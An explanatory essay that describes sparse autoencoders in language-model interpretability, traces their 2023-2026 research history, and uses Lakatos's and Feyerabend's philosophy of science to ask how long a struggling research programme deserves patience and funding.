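# How long a struggling interpretability research programme deserves patience: the case of sparse autoencoders

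## Sparse autoencoders and the decision to continue or stop

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internals. Researchers hoped that each dictionary entry would match a concept a person could name, and from 2023 to early 2025 much of the field worked on the method. SAEs then performed worse than simpler methods on several practical tests. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved its effort elsewhere, while Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, kept investing in SAEs and their descendants. Researchers and funders in any struggling research programme must also decide whether to continue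 or stop.

### What an SAE takes apart

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and many more in large models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers can record all the activations, and can silence or stimulate single neurons to see how the network responds.

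An observer learns very little from seeing a neuron fire if that neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five invented features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two, along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of the others, but rare features are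 seldom active together, and a simple threshold filters out much of the noise. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. If large models do the same, their concepts lie along directions that cut across many neurons, and there are more such directions than neurons. The experiment could confirm superposition in the toy networks only because the experimenters had made up the features. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, which makes almost every later result about SAEs harder to judge.

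One response to superposition is to build models without it. Bricken and colleagues tried this for a long time before giving up. Even when they trained networks to activate only one neuron at a time, individual neurons still responded to more than one feature, because a model can predict the next token better when a neuron represents two features ambiguously than when it represents one cleanly. So they turned to extracting features from ordinary models after training, using SAEs.

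### Encoder, dictionary, decoder

To train an SAE, researchers freeze the language model, run a large body of text through it and save the activations from one place in the network. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes a much longer list $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each position in $z$ is a latent, one entry in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues gave most of their attention to an SAE with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original from the latents that remain above zero:

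$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise a loss with two terms, the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the total size of the latents:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few latents; the constant $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

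An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Suppose an activation is $x = (2,\ 0.2)$ and the dictionary has three directions: $(1,\ 0)$ for French text, $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ for legal wording and $(-0.6,\ -0.8)$ for recipes. The encoder and decoder share these directions, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), and the biases are zero. Multiplying $x$ by each direction gives 2, −1.04 and −1.36. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so $z = (2,\ 0,\ 0)$ and only the French direction is active. The decoder returns $(2,\ 0)$, which has a squared error of 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty is 0.8 and the loss is 0.84. Combining 2.15 units of French with 0.25 of legal wording would reproduce $x$ exactly, but the penalty would be 0.96, so the sparser, slightly inaccurate answer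 has the lower loss.

In the same example, lowering the French latent from 2 to 1.8 raises the error to 0.08 but cuts the penalty to 0.72, so the loss drops to 0.80. The penalty therefore pushes every active latent below its proper size. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents for each activation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give each latent its own threshold and penalise the number of active latents instead of their size. Many latents in large dictionaries also stop firing during training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that this happened to about 65% of the latents in their biggest SAE. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% stop firing before they found remedies that cut the figure to 7%.

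Training produces latents without labels, so somebody has to look at the text on which a latent fires, propose a concept and check it. One of the best-documented cases is a latent for Arabic script in the SAE of Bricken and colleagues, who chose it because it was easy to test. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Cunningham and colleagues automated the work by asking a language model to describe a latent and then predict from the description where it would fire. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the correlation between predicted and actual firing ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

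Estimates of how much of a model an SAE captures depend heavily on the measure used. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure, which compares the resulting damage to the model's predictions with the damage from deleting the activations. But the altered GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that an SAE explains the model, since a dictionary of unlimited size could simply store every activation as its own entry. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for judging whether an SAE was working, but did not find one they trusted.

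### The methods SAEs compete with

Because the internal measures are ambiguous, both critics and defenders turned to downstream tasks, which are practical jobs, such as detecting harmful requests, whose success can be measured without reference to interpretability. A new method has to beat a baseline, a simpler or standard method for the same task. For detection, the usual baseline is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations. For changing behaviour, rivals include steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to or subtract from the activations, and simply asking the model in the prompt. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the training data to check whether a method has learned the property itself or a coincidental pattern in its training examples. Some studies also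 test transcoders, which have the same encoder and decoder structure as SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one point.

A probe needs labels, so it can find only what somebody already thought to look for. Much of the early excitement about SAEs came from the fact that they don't need labels.

### What researchers hoped for

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers try. A complete list of a model's features would allow statements about all of its computation, and might expose "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to test for. They hoped to show that deception features play no part in particular computations, not that a model has no such features, because a model that represents the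 world will represent deception too. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) therefore treated superposition as the obstacle to overcome before the field could achieve its larger aims.

Some researchers call this plan enumerative safety. In the discussion of a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a member of Google DeepMind's team recalled that the initial hope had three parts: finding unknown unknowns, representing them crisply, and ideally decomposing the model's activity completely. Some of these goals demand much more than others. An incomplete dictionary can still lead to a useful discovery, but it can't support a guarantee of safety, because a computation it misses could be the dangerous one. When Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, they warned against reading much into them, since a model can represent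 the concept of lying without lying. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is plenty for exploration but far too little to show that a model contains no dangerous computation.

Not everyone had committed to the full plan. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied in the same discussion that he had long treated SAEs as fancy clustering, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. He argued that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague version should be useful already. He granted that people who had counted on completeness should change their views substantially.

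### From 2023 to 2026

Cunningham and colleagues published their SAEs for small open models in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues followed on 4 October with SAEs for the 512-neuron layer. In 2024 the method reached commercial models. Templeton and colleagues reported SAEs with up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May, and Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described one with 16 million for GPT-4 in June. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that linear probes had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful intent and that their team at Google DeepMind would explore other research. The same month, Anthropic presented studies of Claude's internal computations that used cross-layer transcoders, which extend the transcoder over many layers. That June a position paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), argued for using SAEs for discovery, the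 part of the original hope that had held up best. Google DeepMind continued some work on SAEs, including a suite of SAEs and transcoders that McDougall and colleagues described in a paper dated 16 September 2025. In December the debate widened to the purpose of the field. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a turn from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving chosen safety problems. Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding remained the right goal and had been written off too early. A third post, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, argued that both sides were partly right but had each missed something. Work on SAEs continued in 2026. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), from March, builds on them, and by June a new paper was disputing the finding that simple baselines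 steer models better.

### What exactly is in dispute

People who say that SAEs "work" or "don't work" may be answering any of three questions, and evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

It is unsettled whether the theory behind sparse autoencoders is true. The theory holds that models represent concepts as directions and store more concepts than they have dimensions. Its strong form adds that there is a definite set of concepts for a dictionary to find. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are real components of a model or a convenient description, though they found nearly the same Arabic-script latent in a second network trained from a different random start. Smith and colleagues doubt that a definite set of concepts exists.

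Only comparison with baselines can show whether SAEs are useful now, and they may fail that test even if the theory behind them is right, or pass it even if the theory is wrong. Marks argued that even a flawless SAE might not help a classifier cope with unfamiliar data. If so, losing to a probe is little evidence about whether the SAE's dictionary is right. Smith and colleagues, on the other hand, used latents they regarded as imperfect to catch a fault in their own data. One latent fired on question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions.

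Whether to continue work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depends on how likely their known faults are to be fixed, what success would bring, and what else the same people and computers could be doing. Because the decision concerns the future, neither a true theory nor a poor test score settles it. McDougall and colleagues, who had just trained hundreds of SAEs, acknowledge that a good suite remains costly compared with probes or steering vectors. Smith and colleagues found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

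Philosophers of science distinguish accepting an idea from pursuing it, and people confuse the two when they discuss SAEs. Accepting an idea means treating it as true, or as sound enough to rely on. Pursuing it means working on it because it may prove fruitful. A person can sensibly pursue an idea that is probably false if success would be valuable and the next test is easy to run. So Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* can consistently urge researchers to keep trying to get SAEs right while admitting that they did not help his own research at all. Smith and colleagues stopped most of their work on SAEs without declaring them useless, and said that real progress on the core faults, or an especially promising direction, could lead them to resume it. Even if SAEs are promising enough to justify more research, that is no reason to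 trust one to monitor a deployed model today.

The decision also depends on who is making it. A researcher has only one career and a particular set of skills, and may reasonably pursue work that is unlikely to succeed, or quit early because another problem suits them better. One participant in Google DeepMind's early experiments had become less hopeful about interpretability as a whole and had already moved mostly to other work. A laboratory has a shared budget and its own purpose, so it has to compare SAEs with every other use of the same staff. It can also keep using a tool after it stops trying to improve it.

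What matters for a field is how effort is spread across methods. No single budget or leader determines this; it results from the choices of funders, laboratories, supervisors and students. Smith and colleagues treated the field's allocation of effort separately from their own decision. They speculated that the community had put somewhat too much effort into SAEs, but added that they were not telling everyone to stop. Having too many people on a method is a reason for some of them to leave, but it doesn't determine which ones should.

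## Lakatos's case for patience with young programmes

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who fled to Britain in 1956 and taught at the London School of Economics. He argued that scientists are often right to keep working on a theory that has failed its tests, and he tried to identify when they no longer are. He set out the argument in a 1970 essay, applied it to the writing of history in a 1971 paper, and gave a popular version in a 1973 radio lecture. All three appear in Lakatos's *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) lists education, international relations and clinical psychology among the fields that cite him.

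Lakatos was arguing against Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper held that honest scientists say in advance which result would make them give up a theory. Kuhn, as Lakatos read him, attributed the replacement of one theory by another to group psychology. Lakatos wanted a standard that allowed for stubbornness but still distinguished progress from decline.

### Why a failed test does not end a programme

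A theory produces predictions only in combination with other assumptions. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined that the Jodrell Bank radio telescope had plotted bodies orbiting a distant radio star, and that their positions contradicted the best theory of gravity. Astronomers use a theory of radio optics to calculate those positions, so they could reject that theory and keep the theory of gravity. The contradiction proves only that some part of the combination is wrong. Refuting a theory is therefore different from rejecting it, and Lakatos thought that one strand of Popper's work had conflated the two.

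If scientists had dropped every refuted theory, they would have dropped Newton's theory of gravitation and Einstein's relativity. When Newton published his theory, everyone in the field knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Walter Kaufmann published a refutation of relativity in the year that it appeared. Lakatos concluded that "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". For Lakatos, a better theory must explain what the old one got right and predict things that the old one made improbable or ruled out, and experiments must confirm at least some of those predictions.

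Scientists amend their theories all the time, so Lakatos judged series of theories, which he called research programmes. The members of a programme agree to protect a few central claims, its hard core. When results go against their predictions, they change auxiliary assumptions, which form a protective belt around the core. They also have a plan for what to build next, the positive heuristic.

The core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. He began with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun, although his own third law does not allow a fixed sun. Then he let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them size, made them spin and let them pull on one another. He made most of these changes to resolve difficulties in the theory rather than to accommodate awkward data. Newton knew that each early model was false,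 so he could learn almost nothing from a failed test of one.

### Progressive and degenerating

Suppose a programme produces a series of theories $T_1, T_2, T_3, \dots$, each of which resolves some anomaly in the previous theory and keeps that theory's successes. In the 1970 essay, Lakatos called such a series theoretically progressive if every new theory predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of these predictions. A series is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Each step has to add content, but the confirmations need come only "every now and then". Einstein's theory of gravitation easily met both conditions. It explained what Newton's had explained, accounted for a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit and predicted that light bends near the sun, which eclipse observations confirmed.

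A change to a theory can fail this standard by predicting nothing beyond the facts it was meant to explain, or by making new predictions that all turn out wrong. Lakatos also objected to changes that make correct new predictions but are unconnected to the programme's plan. By this rule, a researcher who tries one patch after another until something works has not shown that the central idea is fertile, even if the final patch works well.

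### Shelter, and verdicts that come late

Some programmes take a long time to predict anything new. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, lagged behind its rival for decades. It looked like a speculative way of redescribing what physicists already knew about heat until 1905, when Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid.

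Lakatos concluded from cases like this that scientists should not drop a budding programme merely because it has yet to overtake a strong competitor. If the programme would count as progressive without that competitor, "it should be sheltered for a while from a powerful established rival". He said on the radio, "One must treat budding programmes leniently", because they may need decades to get off the ground.

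Scientists also learn which experiments were important only in hindsight. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades and treated it as one unsolved puzzle among many. It became famous as evidence against Newton's theory only after Einstein explained it. This makes decisions difficult for anyone who has to act now, since a degenerating stretch may turn out to be the slow start of a long advance. Lakatos accepted this and set no time limit, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend based his main objection on that omission.

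### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's best example of a programme that deserved patience comes from chemistry. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed, in an anonymous paper, that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. A year later he suggested that this was because hydrogen is the one basic substance, and the atoms of every other element are clusters of hydrogen atoms. Many measured weights were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was about 35.5.

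Prout's supporters blamed impure samples. With the methods of the time this was a fair reply, and Lakatos credits them with overturning one theory of purification after another. But chlorine's measured weight stayed near 35.5. The Swiss chemist Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac then proposed that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom, which fits 35.5, and in 1859 Jean-Baptiste Dumas halved the unit again, to a quarter. By Lakatos's own criterion the programme was now degenerating. Every possible weight is within an eighth of a multiple of a quarter, so the hypothesis ruled out much less than before and predicted nothing new.

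In 1860, after some twenty years of careful measurements, Jean Stas concluded that the hypothesis had no foundation. But William Crookes reported in 1886 that a good number of eminent chemists still saw in it "an expression of the truth, masked by some residual or collateral phenomena". Crookes proposed theories to explain the masking, but they were wrong.

Both sides had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two different pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school gave this up. Atoms can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight, and physicists now call such variants of one element isotopes. Francis Aston sorted atoms by mass with an instrument called a mass spectrograph. In 1919 he showed that neon, whose atomic weight is 20.2, is a mixture of atoms with weights very close to 20 and 22. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Francis William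 Aston* records that he won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering isotopes in many non-radioactive elements and for stating the whole-number rule. Chlorine is about 75.8% chlorine-35 and 24.2% chlorine-37, which gives an average of

$$0.758 \times 35 + 0.242 \times 37 \approx 35.48$$

The measured figure, 35.45, is slightly lower because a nucleus loses a little mass when it forms, so even single isotopes only come close to whole numbers. Stas had correctly measured an average. Lakatos quotes Frederick Soddy, who worked on isotopes with Rutherford and compared such results to the average weight of a batch of bottles, some full and others nearly empty.

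By then, about a century had passed since Prout's paper and half a century since Stas's verdict. Lakatos held that "there never was any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme".

### What one recovery cannot show

Prout's case shows that an idea can be worth keeping even when the evidence against it is careful, repeated and accurate. But one recovery is consistent with a success rate of one in two or one in a thousand, and Lakatos could use this example because the hypothesis recovered. Estimating the odds for a stalled programme today would also require counting the programmes that never recovered, and hardly anyone writes their histories.

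Lakatos's way of writing history makes the gap harder to see. His "rational reconstructions" keep the episodes that count as important under his theory of rationality and move the rest to footnotes. Lakatos remarks that Crookes's theories drop out of the reconstructed history because they predicted no new fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then used history to test rival theories of rationality, favouring those that make more of the scientific past look reasonable. Programmes that were abandoned with little notice count for little in such a test. The 1970 essay does mention one long effort that failed, Max Planck's attempt over about a decade to fit his quantum of action into classical physics.

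Lakatos admits that the decisive step in rescuing Prout's hypothesis was a by-product of a distant programme, and that Prout's followers never dreamt of building centrifuges to separate elements by weight. Their patience produced better measurements, which were useful in themselves and helped in the discovery of argon. But a chemist who left the hypothesis in 1860 for more promising work would probably not have delayed its revival by much, since a published idea can survive without anyone being paid to work on it.

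Even Prout's patience is partly Lakatos's invention. In the main text of his essay, Lakatos writes that Prout knew there were many exceptions and trusted that better technique would remove them. In a footnote, he concedes that the real Prout denied there were any exceptions and gave chlorine's atomic weight as exactly 36.

### What an SAE programme would have as its core

The claims about neural networks that researchers use to interpret sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can form a research programme in Lakatos's sense, although the recipe for training SAEs cannot. Lakatos appraised theories, and an SAE is a tool, which is neither true nor false. There is no obvious reason to protect a tool that does a job badly from competition with one that does it well. But scientists need theories to interpret what their instruments show. Lakatos noted that Galileo relied on a theory of optics that barely existed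 when he reported moons around Jupiter. Similarly, researchers can learn about a language model from an SAE's latents only if certain claims about networks are true.

The weakest candidate for a hard core is the claim that networks represent at least some concepts as directions in their activity. It is too weak because competing methods, including linear probes and steering vectors, also assume it. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that the same is true of distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction by swapping part of the model's activity on one input into its activity on another. That work is a June 2026 song mocking both SAEs and their rivals, with long explanatory notes by one of the creators of AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did badly. If the claim about directions were the core, every success for a probe would also be a success for the SAE programme.

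Superposition, the idea that these directions overlap and outnumber the dimensions, explains why a large dictionary might be needed, but it doesn't imply that training will find the right one. SAE researchers must also claim that a network trained without labels to reconstruct activity from a few latents will recover the directions that the model uses. This claim is the best candidate for the core. Without it, an SAE is the fancy clustering that Sam Marks took it to be, which may be useful but gives no special access to the model's workings.

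It is also the claim most open to attack. The notes to *Methodological disaster zone* argue that even an SAE with no reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity would not have a unique dictionary, and that the mathematical conditions that guarantee one are unlikely to hold for real models. If several dictionaries fit equally well, it is hard to say in what sense any of them is the model's own.

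SAE researchers never agreed on a core. This would not have troubled Lakatos, who thought that a core develops slowly, through trial and error, and that historians often identify it only afterwards. Someone deciding on next year's budget should be more careful, because a supporter can begin with "SAEs recover the model's own concepts", fall back to "concepts are directions" after bad results, and keep the programme alive only by dropping nearly all of its claims.

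### How old the programme is

The rule of leniency covers budding programmes, so the starting date matters. *Methodological disaster zone* traces sparse autoencoders to course notes that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced a version in 2013 that keeps only the $k$ largest latents, a method Gao and colleagues later used on GPT-4. In 2017 Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, which turned word vectors (fixed lists of numbers that represent words) into sparse ones that people could interpret. Cunningham and colleagues, and then Bricken and colleagues, applied SAEs to language models in the autumn of 2023.

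When Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in March 2025, SAEs were about fourteen years old, a little over seven years old or eighteen months old, depending on the starting date. By December 2026 these ages are fifteen years, nine years and a little over three years.

When the programme began depends on what we take its core to be. Ng's notes introduced a technique, which can be much older than a theory that borrows it. SPINE is a stronger candidate for the starting point. Its inputs were much simpler than the activity of a modern model, but the notes' author considers its goals the same as those of current SAE work. If the core is that learned representations of language break down into a few nameable parts, the programme began in 2017. If the core is that SAEs recover the directions a network computes with, it began in 2023, a year after Elhage and colleagues gave superposition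 its modern form.

The later date fits Lakatos's rule better, because he meant a programme that "has just entered the competition", and before 2023 SAEs were not competing to explain language models. But defenders who use it cannot blame every early difficulty on the method being new, because one of the main repairs was published in 2013.

On any of these dates SAEs are young by Lakatos's standards, since he was thinking of programmes that took decades. But years are a poor measure of how thoroughly researchers have tried an idea. Chemists could test Prout's hypothesis only as fast as they could purify samples by hand. Few interpretability methods had received as much attention as SAEs by 2025. *Methodological disaster zone* says that people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing for about ten months, from May 2024 to March 2025, and estimates that repeating the training of one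 public collection, Gemma Scope, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in computing. Three years of work with that many people and that much computing may include more attempts than several decades of nineteenth-century chemistry.

### The other conditions

Lakatos would shelter a young programme only if it would look progressive without its rival. SAEs have a reasonable case for meeting this condition up to 2024. If a latent stands for a concept, turning it up should change what the model talks about, and when Anthropic amplified latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought the bridge into all its answers. The Arabic-script latent that recurred in a second network also fits the claim that SAEs recover something real. The newer ways of enforcing sparsity are weaker evidence because they fixed a known fault, which Lakatos counts as progress only if the change also leads to a new fact.

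The move to transcoders is harder to classify. Lakatos allowed that a creative shift in a programme's plan can revive it after a bad spell. The song dismisses transcoders as the same game under a new name, though its author concedes in the notes that this is not really fair. Transcoders count as a creative shift if they lead to correct predictions about models, and SAEs could not have led to the same predictions.

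Lakatos's shelter is meant to protect a weak new programme from a powerful established rival. SAEs fit that description well enough on practical tasks, where linear probes and prompting came first. But probing does not replace the SAE programme in Lakatos's sense, because it does not explain why an unlabelled dictionary contains a latent for Arabic script. When probes outperform SAEs, the result counts far more against using SAEs for detection than against the theory. Within interpretability research, SAEs were themselves the powerful established method from 2024, and Lakatos gives no support to a method in that position. He disliked monopolies in science and wrote that "the sooner competition starts, the better for progress".

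Lakatos also insisted on an honest public record. He thought it "perfectly rational to play a risky game" by staying with a losing programme, but the scores of both sides "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times". Early SAE work did poorly at keeping such a record. As the AxBench co-author complains, the Golden Gate demonstration included no comparison with simply asking the model to talk about the bridge. The record improved in 2025, when Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results that went against their own method.

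Lakatos was less tolerant about funding than his reputation suggests. In the 1971 paper he says that people who stay with a degenerating programme can do so mostly in private. He says journal editors should turn down their papers, and "Research foundations, too, should refuse money". He adds that such decisions call for common sense and will sometimes be controversial. His leniency therefore supports funding SAE work while it still leads to new and correct predictions about models, but not after it has become a series of repairs. Supporters of SAEs could plausibly claim such predictions in 2024, and they now have to show that the work still produces them.

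## Feyerabend's objection that patience has no limit

Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Berkeley, thought that Lakatos's argument justified more patience than Lakatos intended. Feyerabend argued that if a programme deserves time because it may improve, the same reason still applies however long it has struggled. The two men were close friends and meant to publish their dispute as a single book. As Motterlini recounts in *For and Against Method*, Lakatos cornered Feyerabend at a party in 1970, told him to write down his strange ideas and promised to write a reply. Feyerabend's half became *Against Method* (1975), but Lakatos died in February 1974 before writing his.

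### The dilemma

Feyerabend had already published the argument in "Consolations for the Specialist", his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Lakatos judges a programme only in hindsight, because a run of bad years may be the start of a longer advance. Nobody can act on this standard without knowing how long to wait.

If a standard for judging research programmes sets no time limit, supporters of a failing programme can always admit that its record is poor and say that it will recover later. No record can prove them wrong, because a record covers only the past. The standard therefore never requires anyone to stop, and Feyerabend called such standards a "verbal ornament".

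Suppose Lakatos set a limit of ten years without a confirmed new prediction. This rule would forbid continuing with a programme past that point, but the programme might recover in the eleventh year. Lakatos had objected to instant rejection because it would discard theories that were going to improve, and a ten-year limit would discard some of them too. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

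One example comes from Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, compared two programmes for explaining group differences in average IQ scores, one by environment and the other by heredity. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating in comparison with the hereditarian one. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large rises in scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these rises, because the higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this finding put the supposedly degenerate programme in the lead. A funder who had trusted Urbach's verdict and given the environmental programme ten more years would have stopped three years before Flynn's report.

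In *Against Method*, Feyerabend drew the stronger conclusion that nobody can rationally criticise a scientist who stays with a degenerating programme. Chapter 16, which *Feyerabend 16* (2018) quotes at length, compares a declining programme to a caterpillar, which reaches its lowest state just before the butterfly emerges. He argued that if rejecting a faulty new theory is unwise because it might improve, then rejecting a declining programme is also unwise because it might recover. He thought leaving the programme was equally legitimate. Lakatos's standards allow both choices, so they help a scientist describe the programme's situation but not decide whether to stay.

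According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" means that any stricter rule would exclude some work that the reader already counts among the best in science, though readers often take the slogan as advice on how to do research.

The weak step in Feyerabend's argument is from "it may recover" to "staying is reasonable". The early failures of a new programme tell us little, because hardly anyone has tried to repair it. After a hundred failed repairs, the case for patience can be much weaker even though recovery is still possible. Feyerabend could reply that this assumes past failures are a guide to future ones, and that Lakatos's standards alone do not include that assumption. He would be right about Lakatos, but people who have to make decisions can hardly do without the assumption.

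A limit on patience can be reasonable even if it is arbitrary. A town that sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour could equally well have chosen 48, but it still has a good reason to set some limit, because fast driving kills people. A deadline for research can be justified in the same way, but the justification has to include what is lost by waiting, which Lakatos's definitions of progress and degeneration leave out.

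### Tenacity and proliferation

Feyerabend did have advice for scientists. In the same essay he defended two principles, one for keeping theories and one for replacing them.

Under the principle of tenacity, scientists should choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even if it meets considerable difficulties, because theories can improve and experimental results can be misleading. When Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, an attempt to detect the earth's motion through space, his result conflicted with relativity. Physicists needed about twenty-five years to explain it satisfactorily, and Hendrik Lorentz, a leading physicist, had given up in despair long before.

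Feyerabend's more general reason is that a new theory and the sciences needed to test it don't develop together. To check Copernicus's astronomy with a telescope, an observer needed to know how the atmosphere, the lenses and the eye affect what a person sees. A good theory of vision is unlikely to arrive in the same decade as a new theory of the planets, and until it does, the new astronomy may conflict with observations and still be right.

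If contrary facts cannot remove a theory, something else must, or scientists would never abandon one. Feyerabend's answer was the principle of proliferation, under which scientists should invent and develop rival theories even when the current one looks fully justified. A rival can show that a difficulty everyone had treated as minor is serious, and can offer a way to solve it. For example, physicists could use Brownian motion to refute the older theory of heat only after bringing in the kinetic theory, which explained the motion. Once a rival looks more promising than the current theory, scientists who follow the principle of tenacity should switch, because that principle was to choose the most promising theory in the first place.

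Feyerabend thought both principles should operate all the time. Kuhn had described long periods of work under one theory, broken by revolutions. Feyerabend replied that nineteenth-century physics contained three incompatible approaches at once: mechanics, a theory of heat that did not rely on atoms, and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell. He argued that classical physics fell because a minority of physicists brought these approaches into conflict. He also had a moral reason, since he held that the highest value is the happiness and full development of the individual. He was pleased to find that science benefits when people follow their own inclinations.

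For a researcher, this means sticking with a chosen idea through its failures while other people develop rival ideas. It doesn't settle how many people should work on each, or for how long. Experiments also cost more than ideas, so a field that lets everyone invent theories still can't let everyone train large dictionaries on a frontier model.

Feyerabend's definition of tenacity also depends on a judgement that his dilemma seems to make impossible. Picking the theory that "promises" the most requires using past performance as some guide to the future. He seems to have enjoyed this tension. Later in the essay he wrote that science should be more irrational than Lakatos and "Feyerabend" were prepared to admit, and explained that he meant the Feyerabend who had written the earlier sections.

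Feyerabend, who argued for proliferation, would have wanted more work on alternatives to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) while they dominated interpretability, however well they were doing, because some of a method's faults are hard to see without a rival to compare it with.

### Lakatos's reply

Lakatos answered that he was appraising research programmes, not advising scientists. On his view, scientists may join any programme they like, and they may stay with a degenerating one even after a rival has overtaken it, provided they admit its poor record.

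The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a state in which the police can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. Motterlini opens his book with an invented dialogue that paraphrases the two men's writings. In it, Feyerabend describes a thief who may steal as much as he wants, and whom the police praise as an honest man because he admits to stealing.

The joke about the thief is a little unfair. A duty to publish a programme's record forbids false advertising and helps funders make better decisions. But the duty covers only what researchers say about a programme, not whether they should work on it. The comparison with a thief also requires a victim. A retired chemist who spends the evenings on a hopeless theory takes nothing from anybody, whereas a team that uses a tenth of a laboratory's computing budget leaves less for its colleagues. The complaint is therefore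 fair only when a programme uses resources that other people could have used.

Lakatos did allow for a kind of sanction when he said that journals and research foundations should reject work from degenerating programmes. In Motterlini's dialogue, Feyerabend replies that Lakatos wants his standards to be both permissive and restrictive. The standards themselves rule out nothing, but when conservative editors and foundations enforce them, a degenerating programme becomes very hard to pursue, even though nobody has shown that pursuing it is unreasonable.

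This rejoinder is largely right. If the chance of recovery justifies the scientist in staying, the foundation has to take the same chance into account. The foundation has one reason of its own to refuse a programme, which is that it can't pay everyone. But that reason applies only when another applicant would make better use of the money, and the foundation can't judge that from one programme's record alone.

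Refusing a programme money also changes the record on which people will later judge it. Lakatos wrote that a brilliant school of scholars, with a rich society to pay for a few well-planned tests, might push any fantastic programme ahead. If so, a programme without money will make fewer successful predictions, and the people who cut its funding will feel vindicated. SAEs, by contrast, had plenty of talent and computing behind them in 2024, so some of their successes that year may reflect the effort put into them more than the quality of the idea. That support also makes their later failures harder to excuse.

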